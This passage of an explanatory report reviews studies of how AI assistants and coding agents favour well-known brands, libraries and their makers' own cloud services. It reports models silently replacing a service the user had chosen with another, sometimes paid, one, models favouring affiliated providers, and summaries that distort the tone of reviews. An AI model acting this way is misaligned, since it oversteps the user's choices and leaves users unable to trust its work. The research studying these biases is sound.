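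The paper's claims are more careful than the marketing. Iannelli and Ai write that their results are not advice to manufacture mentions, and they report several findings that weaken the commercial story, including the visits that came before the mention. The search lift stayed between 3.6 and 5.2 points when they changed the comparison weeks or dropped any one product category.

But outsiders can't check much of this, because Iannelli and Ai withhold the panel's size, the number of users in each analysis and the number of cases in each group as commercially sensitive. The confidence intervals give some idea of how precise the estimates are, but they don't show whether the panel's members resemble other users or whether a few product types supplied most of the recommendations.

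The true effect could be larger or smaller than 4.3 points. Iannelli and Ai describe their rates as a lower bound on influence, because the panel misses people who act in an app, in a shop or more than a week later. But some of the lift may come from interest people already had before the conversation, which would push the estimate up.

### Changing the tone of a review

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego had language models summarise product reviews and tested how the summaries affected people's choices. They report that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review.

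In the test, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more. These were stated intentions, and nobody had to spend their own money.

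ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, such as two electric kettles. If so, 52% is close to chance, and 84% is the share of people who preferred one product to the other, not the share who wanted either one.

Alessa and colleagues say in a reply to reviewers that their experiment used summaries in which the model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a summary makes a product sound better than the reviewer thought it was, not that AI summaries in general raise sales by a third.

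The university reports that models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases when summarizing them, but this average also includes summaries of news interviews, where changes were more common. For product reviews alone, the six models averaged about 22%. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each text was positive, neutral or negative. It matched reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time, so some of the apparent changes are probably its mistakes.

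Most of the changes also made the summary less positive than the review, which doesn't fit ScienceBlog's statement that the models tend to lean positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives separate results for four of the models. Only about 4% of their summaries were positive when the original review wasn't. The most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. In one published example, a customer liked a Samsung tablet at first but later returned it, and the judge rated the review neutral and the summary negative.

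If 4% of summaries wrongly become positive and each of those raises the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average effect across all summaries is roughly 1.3 points, which shows how much the selection matters. Summaries that make a good review sound lukewarm could cancel out this effect. The models were also small or dated by late-2026 standards, so current assistants may change the tone of reviews more or less often.

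One reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and that any summary has to leave things out. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether models distort reviews more than people do. Readers may also find a summary easier to act on because it is shorter than the original, whatever its tone. Comparing the misleading summaries with accurate ones of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of tone.

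The experiment is about framing, which means presenting the same thing more or less favourably. Nobody had told the models to promote anything, yet an inaccurate summary could change which product people chose. But both groups read about the same product, one in a customer's words and the other in a model's. Everyone therefore knew that the product existed and was on offer, so the 32-point gap can't be the effect of naming it.

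## How brands get into answers when nobody pays

Nobody pays for most of the names in an assistant's answers, but some brands still appear far more often than others. A well-known brand can gain an advantage from the model's memory, the searches the model writes, the pages those searches return and the final choice of names.

### From memory to the answer

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) followed brands through these steps using questions about US home internet. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions every day for 90 days. They then sent the questions again through the developer interfaces, which show what ChatGPT's model searches for and which pages it gets back. To measure model memory, they switched off web search and asked which brands and websites the models would recommend. Chen and Koudas run the monitoring platform that collected the answers,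 and the questions concern the business of an internet provider that uses the platform.

ChatGPT rewrote each question as about four short searches, and 28% of those searches included a brand that the user hadn't named. When the model had recommended a brand from memory, it wrote that brand into its searches in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands.

Some of those names could have come from pages that ChatGPT had just found. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, therefore looked only at the first search, which the model writes before it has seen any web page. They split brands into fifths by popularity. Of the brands mentioned in GPT-5.5's travel answers, the first search already contained 45% of those in the most popular fifth, but only 7% of those in the least popular. For insurance, the shares were 8% and 1%. They report a clear rise with popularity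 in only these two of the four sectors.

ChatGPT's memory also affected which pages it cited. It received 26 pages per question on average and cited three of them. Websites it had named from memory ranked higher in its search results, and its odds of citing them were 1.6 times those of citing other websites at the same position.

In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT cited only pages that its searches had returned, but in 46% of its mentions of brands the user hadn't named, none of the cited pages contained the name. Monaco and colleagues checked every retrieved page, cited or not, and found the name on at least one of them for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's mentions. The two figures are compatible, since most retrieved pages go uncited and Chen and Koudas tested a much smaller model. Finding the name on a page also doesn't prove that the model got it there, because the model may have searched for that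 brand in the first place.

Vendors that the model can't name without a web search depend on what the search finds. Chen and Koudas repeated the study with questions about proposal-writing software for architects and engineers, a market of small companies. ChatGPT included a brand name in only 3% of these searches and got vendors' names from the results. When an outside website cited in the answer named a vendor, the odds that ChatGPT would name it too were about 40 times higher. For the internet providers, the odds were about four times higher, because ChatGPT often named those companies anyway.

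### Popularity bias in 19,200 answers

Popularity bias is the tendency to name widely known brands more often than less known ones. To measure it, Monaco and colleagues wrote 80 questions based on what Italians type into Google, 20 each for insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. They asked every question once without describing the user and once with each of three short descriptions of a buyer. They did this with web search on and off, ten times each, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar:

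80 questions × 4 versions of the user × 2 search settings × 10 repeats × 3 assistants = 19,200 answers

The analysis covers 1,176 brands that at least one assistant mentioned five or more times in a sector. A brand's mention rate is the percentage of answers that name it. Its popularity depends on v, the average number of Google searches for its name per month in Italy. Popularity bias is the slope b of the line that best fits the brands:

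mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + v)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in searches adds about b percentage points to the mention rate. This slope, b, was 0.87 with web search off and 0.89 with it on, so a brand with 100,000 searches a month appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of 100 than a brand with 10,000.

That is a bigger difference than it sounds, because assistants mention most brands very rarely. The least popular fifth had an average mention rate below 1%, while the rate for the most popular fifth was between 1.2% and 5.3%, depending on the assistant. With search on, the assistants mentioned and cited the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. (This comparison covers only brands whose official website the researchers had identified.)

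The overall slope hardly changed when the assistants could search the web, even though searching could have brought in more lesser-known brands. This average combines increases and decreases. Perplexity almost never named an insurer when answering from memory, and its slope for insurance rose from 0.06 to 0.97 when it could search. Its slope for sport fell from 0.79 to 0.45. Gemini searched in only 44% of the answers where it could have.

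Describing the buyer reduced the bias a little. The slope fell from 0.98 with no description to 0.80 for a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible. Monaco and colleagues suggest that the assistant then has to match brands to a budget and can't just list the best-known ones.

Part of the slope may reflect the range of products a company sells rather than favouritism. A company that insures cars, boats and homes is a sensible answer to many of the 20 insurance questions, while a pet insurer fits only one. Companies with a wide range probably also attract more searches, and the analysis doesn't adjust for this. On the other hand, the sample leaves out brands that the assistants rarely or never named. If those are mostly obscure, the real gap between famous and unknown brands is wider than measured.

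### Swapping the name on a page

An audit like this can't separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its products' quality, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment. For each of 24 questions from the audit, they gave four models five product pages and had them answer from those pages, with web search off, and rank all five. The researchers changed only the brand and product names on one page. The other four pages stayed the same. For a question about running shoes, for example, they showed the same page under the name of its real maker, ASICS, and under the names of Nike, Mizuno and an invented brand called Kervino.

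They also rewrote the page in three ways, giving it a clearer structure, smoother prose or a more authoritative tone without changing the facts. Such rewriting is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing web content so that AI systems name or cite it more often. The models produced 38,400 rankings in the main experiment.

| Change to the page | Average places gained (out of five) | 95% confidence interval |
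|---|---|---|
| True brand and product name, instead of invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand instead of an invented one, both with an invented product name | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| True product name instead of an invented one, same brand | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Less popular real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| More popular real brand instead of a less popular one | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
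| Rewritten text instead of the original | 0.02 | −0.001 to 0.049 |

The page had an average rank of 3.21 with its true names, where 1 is the top, and 3.65 with invented names. This advantage of a familiar brand over an unfamiliar one with the same description is called familiarity bias. It was largest for fashion and beauty, at 0.68 places, and smallest for sport, at 0.26. Rewriting made almost no difference, but the test did not cover GEO that adds new claims.

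The page also did about as well under a more popular real brand as under a less popular one, although the confidence interval does not rule out a modest difference. Even the less popular brands had appeared in the assistants' earlier answers, so none was truly obscure. The popularity bias in the 19,200 answers may therefore arise mainly when a model comes up with candidates, and less when it compares candidates it has been given.

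### One real brand against nine invented ones

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, ran a more extreme test with ten skincare products that had the same ingredients, price, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. One came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands with names like AquaVita Rejuvenate. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each had to recommend one product. They chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance. In a smaller test with USB cables and batteries, the real brands, Anker and Duracell, also won every time.

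A perfect record shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. If ten products are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for one name can decide every trial. To measure the strength, Chu and Hou compared the real brand with one invented rival at a time and improved the rival's offer. The rival won 4% to 6% of the time when the offers were equal, and 64% to 80% of the time with the smallest improvement they tested.

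They estimate that the two brands would be level if the rival had any one of these:

- a rating 0.075 stars higher
- a price 7.3% lower
- 1.6 times as many reviews

Nobody tested these thresholds directly. They are estimates from a straight line drawn between no improvement and the smallest improvement tested, which was about a tenth of a star, a 10% discount or twice as many reviews.

Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the model. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini picked it 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%. Even when the invented brand had the largest advantage, Claude picked the real brand more than half the time.

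The models gave up the familiar brand for false evidence as well as for a better product. When the rival's description cited a clinical trial that had never taken place, the models chose the rival 73% of the time, even though its price, rating and reviews had not improved. Claims of limited stock had much less effect, at 12%.

Chu and Hou also tried a simple retrieval system that gave the model only the five descriptions, out of ten, that were closest in wording to the user's request. The real brand usually ranked near the bottom. When no rival made special claims, the real brand never reached the model, so its recommendation rate fell from 100% to zero. The search text contained no brand name, unlike many of the searches that ChatGPT writes. Retrieval doesn't automatically favour known brands, but a model that writes its own search can bring in its preferences through the wording.

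It isn't clear whether the models were favouring the known brand or avoiding the unknown ones, though a new company would lose ties in either case. Chu and Hou argue for a preference, since a model that avoided new names would choose one only if it had a bigger advantage. But in Monaco and colleagues' experiment, real brands did about equally well whatever their popularity, and only the invented ones fell clearly behind, which looks more like avoidance.

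### Different runs and different needs

Asking an assistant once shows only one of the answers it might give. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, propose asking many times and calculating a Brand Recommendation Probability:

BRP@k = runs in which the brand is among the first k names ÷ all runs

Suppose you ask an assistant to recommend a running watch ten times, and it names five brands each time. Polar comes second in two lists, comes fourth in four and doesn't appear in the other four. Its BRP@5 is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Its BRP@3, which counts only the first three names, is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

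A companion measure, the mean reciprocal rank, also depends on the brand's position. Each run scores 1 divided by that position, or 0 if the brand is missing. Polar's average is (2 × ½ + 4 × ¼) ÷ 10 = 0.2. A brand that came second every time would have a BRP@5 of 100% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5.

With web search off, Malthouse and colleagues asked six models, 40 times each, for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. All 240 lists of drills named DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, and only the order changed. Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared, so both had a BRP@5 of zero. L.L.Bean jackets and Braun coffee makers never appeared either. Because the lists were limited to five brands, a zero could mean that a model would have put the brand sixth or that it would never suggest it.

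These brand lists varied much less than the product lists in the earlier study of shopping questions, where only 18% of products appeared in both of two ChatGPT answers. One likely reason is that a category has a few big makers but many products. Web search also adds variation. Chen and Koudas found that two ChatGPT runs on the same day shared under 3% of their searches and 15% of their cited pages. Yet for any two brands, the same one came first in roughly four out of five answers to a question. The names vary less than the sources, as one would expect if many of the names come from the model's memory.

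Two studies found that assistants favour brands people look up on Google, though neither shows whether the searches cause the recommendations. Monaco and colleagues used Google searches to define popularity. Malthouse and colleagues compared five signs of visibility, including advertising and press coverage, and found that Google search interest best predicted a high place. But they found little relationship between recommendations and BrandZ salience, a commercial measure of how readily people think of a brand, which seems to contradict the idea of popularity bias. The models often recommended Viking cruises and hardly ever Disney's, although Disney's salience was much higher.

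Stating a need can bring in brands that a bare request leaves out. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 descriptions of people who might want a drill, such as a hobbyist who watches YouTube tutorials and builds things at weekends. With these descriptions, Craftsman's BRP@5 rose from zero to 35.4%. When the request used phrases from Craftsman's own marketing, it reached 81.3%. For L.L.Bean the figures were zero, 5.4% and 88.5%. The models clearly had both brands in memory but seldom named them in response to ordinary requests. Malthouse and colleagues chose these two brands because they had started at zero. Their figures could only go up, and the rise isn't typical of brands in general.

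Mid-sized brands' chances of being recommended depend the most on who is asking, according to *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at a company called Unusual, and their paper discusses how brands should optimise for AI answers. They had ten imaginary buyers, from the founder of a one-person business to a purchasing executive, ask the same questions 2,000 times in total. Market leaders mostly stayed on the list whoever asked, while up to 75% of the mid-sized brands changed from one buyer to another. Some of that change is ordinary variation between runs. Even for the same buyer, only 42% to 51% of all the recommended brands appeared in both halves of the runs, compared with an overlap of 22% to 35% between two different buyers.

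### Brands from particular countries

Models can also favour brands by origin. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) found that models of the time linked positive qualities more with global brands than with local ones, though country of origin could sometimes help the local brand.

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked models 2,070 questions about ten topics, including cars, phones and universities. They took up to five recommendations from each answer and compared how many went to each region. For running shoes, GPT-4o gave American brands roughly 4.4 times as many recommendations as European ones (an average natural-log ratio of 1.48) and about seven times as many as Asian ones. Of the world's ten best-selling running-shoe brands, four are American, three are European and three are Asian. Tesla appeared in 92% of GPT-4o's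 answers about electric cars, although China's BYD sells more.

A model's country of origin only partly explains which brands it prefers. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had a weaker American tilt overall, but for running shoes it preferred American brands to Asian ones by about nine to one, a stronger preference than GPT-4o's. None of the three models favoured American phones over Asian ones.

The tests date from March 2025 and used models that are now long outdated. The researchers worked in Sweden but asked in English and gave no location. Verizon is a reasonable suggestion for an American who wants a phone contract, so some of the tilt may come from assistants answering as if the user were American.

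Chinese and international models differed more sharply in *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which also advises brands on GEO. In answers to 1,909 English queries, the Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands 96.8% of the time and the international models 31.2%. For Western brands, the figures were 81.3% and 72.1%. The Chinese models mentioned more brands of every kind, but that accounts for only a small part of the 66-point gap for Chinese brands.

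### Is a well-known name evidence of quality?

A shopper choosing between CeraVe and an unfamiliar brand with the same price and rating has decent reasons to pick CeraVe. The company has a reputation to lose and will probably still exist if something goes wrong. Monaco and colleagues accept that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. On this view, the 670 wins were a sensible way to break a tie, especially since two of the three models readily switched to a slightly better offer.

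A name can also supply facts that a description leaves out. Chen and Koudas gave the models sets of five products with profiles of equal length, and either showed or hid the brand names. When ChatGPT's model could see the names, Spectrum fell out of its top three 33 percentage points more often, while Google Fiber gained 12 points. The questions were about fibre internet and Spectrum is a cable company, so a well-informed human adviser might also have ranked it lower. Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16 points, so fame alone doesn't explain the effect of a name.

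But the preference remained in another test, where the prompt stated that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information. ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. The name's influence was therefore a mistake. This was a small model, and a larger one might follow the instruction better.

The evidence on countries also suggests that not every preference is a judgement of quality. A Chinese brand's products are equally good whether a Chinese or an American model is answering. If one group of models names Chinese brands three times as often as the other, at least one group is responding to something other than quality, perhaps what buyers can get locally or just what was in the training text.

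To find out how often the preference is justified, researchers would have to compare assistants' choices with an independent measure of quality across all similarly priced products. Monaco and colleagues suggest this comparison as future work. Sales figures, which Rienecker and colleagues used as one check, are a poor measure of quality because they again measure popularity.

Even a justified preference for established brands can harm new companies, which can't earn a reputation if assistants keep suggesting the old ones. It can also mislead readers who already know that Garmin is a big name. If they take the assistant's suggestion of Garmin as a separate judgement of the watch, they may be counting the brand's fame twice.

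## When the assistant picks software, methods or its own maker's services

A programmer might ask a coding agent, an assistant that can edit files and run commands on a computer, to add payments to a website. The agent may pick a payment company, install that company's software and write code that relies on it before the programmer has read the company's name. The programmer may then have nothing left to do, whereas someone who gets the answer "Garmin, Coros, or Polar" still has to choose a watch and buy it.

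Programmers build most software from parts that other people wrote. A library is a package of ready-made code for a job such as reading spreadsheets. A cloud service does the job on another company's computers, usually for a fee. Either one becomes a dependency, meaning that the program won't work without it. Ong and Vikati (2026) point out in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* that the tool an agent picks is the one that ends up in the released product. If an agent stores a website's files with Amazon, the upload code uses Amazon's commands and the files sit on Amazon's machines. Each later feature that handles files adds more such code, so switching gets harder over time.

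A programmer who does nothing accepts the agent's choice. Anyone who later finds the name in the code may assume the agent had a good reason for choosing it.

### Familiar libraries

Models often use well-known libraries that a task doesn't need. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python programming tasks. The tasks didn't name a library, but the prompt told the models to use one. NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. A reference solution is only one correct answer, so using NumPy wasn't always a mistake. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. Results were similar when the researchers softened the instruction to use a library.

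The models also favoured older libraries. When asked to start a web server, they used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, released in 2018, in 9%. FastAPI was gaining followers much faster on GitHub, the site where many programmers share code. Follower growth is also a measure of popularity, so it shows that the models lagged behind programmers' tastes but doesn't show that they chose worse software.

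*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that assistants write better code for popular languages and frameworks than for less popular ones. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes with Flask therefore has a practical reason to use it, even if an expert would do better with something else. But this makes it hard for a new library to catch up, because programmers who rely on assistants will have more trouble using it. *The Matthew Effect* leaves open how much of the gap between popular and less popular tools comes from AI and how much would exist anyway.

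### Recommending one thing and using another

The code a model writes is a poor guide to what it would recommend. Twist and colleagues asked models to write the initial code for five projects that need speed or close control of the computer, such as a trading platform that must react quickly. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, although it is relatively slow and not the usual choice for such work. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

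The researchers then asked the models to list the best languages for the same projects. In 33 of the 40 combinations (83%), the model's top recommendation was not the language it had used most. The models seldom ranked Python highly and sometimes left it out.

An assistant that writes a trading system in Python might not name Python if asked for the best language for trading. A manager who takes the code as a recommendation could therefore be wrong about what the assistant would have said, and also about which language is best for trading systems. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may be more consistent.

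Agents working on existing projects have less room to choose. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents proposed to public projects. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of the changes but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. In total, they used 3,988 different outside libraries.

Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow choices in the earlier tests. But much of it probably comes from the 1,832 projects, which were in four languages, since an agent will often use an unusual library if the project already depends on it. A few changes that set up new projects also supplied much of the variety in new dependencies. An agent's own preferences are therefore likely to matter most at the start of a project, when nobody has chosen anything yet.

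### Measuring a lopsided choice

Cloud services raise the stakes because somebody has to pay for them. To measure how unevenly models choose between providers, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, used the Gini index, which is best known as a measure of income inequality:

GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ ÷ (n × Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers, and xᵢ is how often the model used provider i, counting from the least used to the most used. If a model writes 100 programs and uses each of four providers 25 times, the index is 0. If it uses three of them 5 times each and the fourth 85 times, the index is:

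(−3 × 5 − 1 × 5 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 85) ÷ (4 × 100) = 240 ÷ 400 = 0.60

With four providers the index can't go above 0.75, even if one of them gets everything. The limit rises towards 1 as the number of providers grows.

Seven models from 2023 and 2024 wrote programs for 30 purposes, such as sending email or hosting a website. The median index was 0.80, which is what ten providers would produce if one got 90% of the programs and the other nine shared the rest equally. Speech recognition had the highest average index, at 0.91. More than 78% of the speech recognition programs used Google's services, although the prompts asked for "open-source services" and Zhang and colleagues describe Google's speech recognition as a paid service.

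A high index doesn't prove bias, because a good adviser would also score close to the maximum if one service were clearly the best for a job. As a rough check, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but the models used Amazon in over 30% of cloud-hosting programs and Microsoft in only 2%. Market share doesn't measure quality, but the gap suggests that the models weren't simply copying what companies use. The models could instead be reflecting what is popular among programmers who publish their code, or the makers' choice of training data.

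### Replacing a service nobody asked to change

A model can also replace a service the programmer has already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead.

Zhang and colleagues then found 11,582 such replacements in 571,057 responses to requests to work on existing code, a rate of 2.0%. Replacements were most common when the model was debugging a program or translating it into another language, and occurred in only 0.3% of responses when it was adding tests or features. Google gained the most, with 14.9% of replacements, and Microsoft lost the most, with 11.5%. About 85% of replacements went to providers other than Google, so the model's habit of rewriting too freely explains more of them than a preference for one company does.

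A rate of 2% is low for a single request but not for someone who makes dozens a day. The programmer also asked for something else, so has no particular reason to check which service the code now uses. In one test, 87% of participants didn't directly notice a replacement and accepted the code.

Specific instructions helped much more than general ones. The researchers tested several on 200 requests, about half of them chosen because they had led to replacements before. Without extra instructions, the seven models replaced the service the user had named in about 30% of responses on average. Telling them to keep using that service cut this to about 10%, while asking them to answer fairly and objectively raised it to about 44%. It isn't clear why, but prompting a model to give alternatives more weight may also make it more likely to switch to one.

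### What Claude Code installs

Ong and Vikati tested what an agent picks when it can install software itself. They published the results through Amplifying, a firm that sells private tests to makers of programming tools, measuring how often agents pick their products. The firm benefits if vendors believe these picks determine which of them succeed.

In February 2026 they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four small new projects. They wrote 100 requests covering 20 kinds of tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use", and none of them named a product. Not every request suited every project, which left 270 combinations:

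270 requests × 3 Claude models × 3 repeats = 2,430 responses

The researchers wiped the agent's changes after each request. Other copies of Claude Code then read each response and recorded its main pick, which was clear in 2,073 responses.

For some tasks, Claude Code picked the same product almost every time. It picked GitHub Actions 152 times out of 162 for automatically testing and releasing code, and Stripe 64 times out of 70 for payments. It mentioned other well-known products but never picked them. Redux, a library that keeps track of what a web page is showing, appeared 23 times in passing and twice as a second choice. Someone who reads the conversation learns that Redux exists, but the finished program doesn't include it.

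The most common single pick was no product at all. In 252 responses, or 12%, Claude Code mainly wrote the feature itself. It did so in 12 of the 20 categories, whereas Stripe could only win in payments, so this total makes custom code look more dominant than it was. Custom code came first in just three categories:

- feature flags, which are switches for turning parts of a program on and off (69%)
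- authentication, or logging users in (48%)
- real-time updates, where it narrowly led a divided field (21%)

When Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom-code picks by hand, about 80% really were built from scratch and the rest were ambiguous.

Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead of making a main pick in only 136 responses, fewer than 6% of the total. For example, it asked how many background jobs the program would have to handle. The shopping assistants in earlier tests usually asked questions too, but they named products in the same answer. An agent has a stronger reason to wait for the user's reply, because undoing an installation takes more work than ignoring a product name.

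The test can't show whether the picks were good. Ong and Vikati write that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. The existing project also determined some picks, since an agent will naturally use FastAPI in a project already built with it. All three repeats of a request with the same model and project gave the same pick 73% of the time.

### More custom code from newer models

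Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test in summer 2026 with Fable 5, then the most powerful Claude model on general release. The test produced 810 responses, 761 of them with a clear pick. The table compares the most common picks in some of the categories. Caching means storing recent results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again.

| Job | Three earlier models, February | Fable 5, summer |
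|---|---|---|
| Testing and releasing code | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Buttons, menus and other page elements | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Authentication | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable 5's picks. The figure was 20.5% for Opus 4.8, which has the same training cutoff, and between 11% and 14% for the three earlier models. Amplifying concludes that the newer models are more likely to write custom code instead of using an existing product. That fits the data, but all five models come from one company, and changes to Claude Code between February and June could have contributed to the increase.

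Agents kept choosing familiar products where code can't easily replace them. An agent can write a simple cache in a few minutes, but its code can't replace a company that processes credit card payments. This makes Stripe's perfect score look less like an unthinking preference for the brand, though it doesn't explain why agents always chose Stripe over other payment companies.

The newer models didn't always favour the oldest libraries. For connecting a JavaScript program to its database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, from 2019, in 79% of cases, while Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, from 2022. These percentages come from at most 15 responses per model, but they suggest that language models' preference for long-established libraries isn't permanent, and that a vendor's position can change completely when a new model comes out.

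Custom code can also contain an endorsement. In 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable 5 named a product that could replace the code later. All 16 caches it wrote named Redis. According to a typical note, the programmer could swap in Redis once the program ran on several machines. Whoever maintains the program may find that note a year later and treat it as advice. Amplifying calls such a build "a deferred sale", which describes it from the vendor's point of view. The note is useful to the programmer as a guide to when the simple version will stop being enough, but it doesn't compare Redis with its competitors.

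The reason for a pick sometimes had little to do with quality. In one response, Fable 5's stated reason for writing its own login system was that Supabase, a hosted service, needs an account only the user can create. A product that agents can install without a human therefore has an advantage over an equally good one that needs a human to set it up.

### Favouring the maker's own services

None of this shows whether models favour the companies that made them. Google sells both the Gemini models and cloud services that Gemini might use in the programs it writes. It was in a similar position when its search engine favoured its shopping service. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a test that measures this kind of self-preference.

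VIBench covers 20 jobs, such as translating text or storing files, that several cloud providers can do. The prompts require an outside service, so writing custom code instead isn't an option. A Google model that picks Google half the time isn't necessarily biased, because Google's service may be popular or well suited to the job. Catal and colleagues therefore compared ten models with ties to a cloud provider against three without any known ties: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Self-preference is the difference between the two:

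self-preference = Σ wₛ × (pₛ − cₛ)

For each job s, pₛ is the share of the model's programs that use its maker's or partner's services, and cₛ is the average share for the three unaffiliated models. The weight wₛ is the fraction of the model's programs written for that job. A program that uses two providers counts as half for each.

Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 47.0% of its direct answers, where the model writes one piece of code in reply to a prompt. The unaffiliated models used Google in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, or 28.2% on average:

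47.0% − 28.2% = 18.8 pp

In agent work, each model had to create a project of ten files. Gemini 2.5 Flash's use of Google rose to 71.4% in the four files that matched the direct tasks, while the average for the unaffiliated models rose only to 32.2%. Its self-preference was therefore 39.2 points. Seven affiliated models took both tests:

| Model | Maker's or partner's services | Direct answers | Agent work |
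|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 pp | +39.2 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 pp | +16.3 pp |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 pp | +30.8 pp |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 pp | +18.2 pp |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI and Microsoft | +0.5 pp | +6.9 pp |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 pp | +2.4 pp |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 pp | +3.3 pp |

All seven models tested in agent work favoured the company they were affiliated with, but not all models did so in direct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google less than the unaffiliated models did, and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite, which took only the direct test, used Amazon 13.8 points less. The results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were too close to zero to count as a preference either way.

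Differences in percentage points can also make a strong preference for a small provider look weak. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in only 3.2% of its direct answers, but that was about 16 times the average for the unaffiliated models.

Giving the model a list of alternatives had mixed effects. In agent work, Nova Pro's self-preference fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points when the prompt described several providers' services, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at about 39. Four of the models used their affiliated providers' services in 67% of the relevant files when those services were listed first, and in 30% when they were listed last. In direct answers, the order made no clear difference overall. Leaving the affiliated provider off the list cut its share to under 1% in both agent work and direct answers. A company can therefore greatly reduce an agent's use of a provider by controlling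 which options the agent sees.

Catal and colleagues measured what the models chose, not why. They caution that the results don't show intent, or that the chosen services are worse. The simplest explanation may be that a company trains its models on plenty of its own documentation. The comparison with unaffiliated models removes preferences that all models share. But the control group had only three models, and their use of Google in direct answers ranged from 19% to 34%. Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed self-preference whichever of the three the researchers compared it with. The researchers didn't test any Claude model, so VIBench can't explain Claude Code's picks.

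### From one file to the rest of the project

An early choice can spread to parts of a project where it isn't needed. Besides the four files that matched the direct tasks, each VIBench project had two helper files and four for other jobs. For instance, a project about recording errors also needed files to summarise, translate, search and check text. A program can store its error records with Amazon and translate them with Google, so the first choice doesn't have to determine the later ones.

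For projects whose first file used services from the model's own maker, Catal and colleagues measured that maker's share of the four later files. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google services in the first file of 75.6% of projects. In those projects, Google's share of the later files was 90.3%.

Using one provider throughout can be sensible, because the programmer then has one account, bill and set of passwords. Unaffiliated models also stayed with one provider. In projects that both they and Gemini 2.5 Flash had started with Google, Google's share of the later files was 45.2% for the unaffiliated models and 91.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference was just as large for GPT-5.4 Mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like the unaffiliated models.

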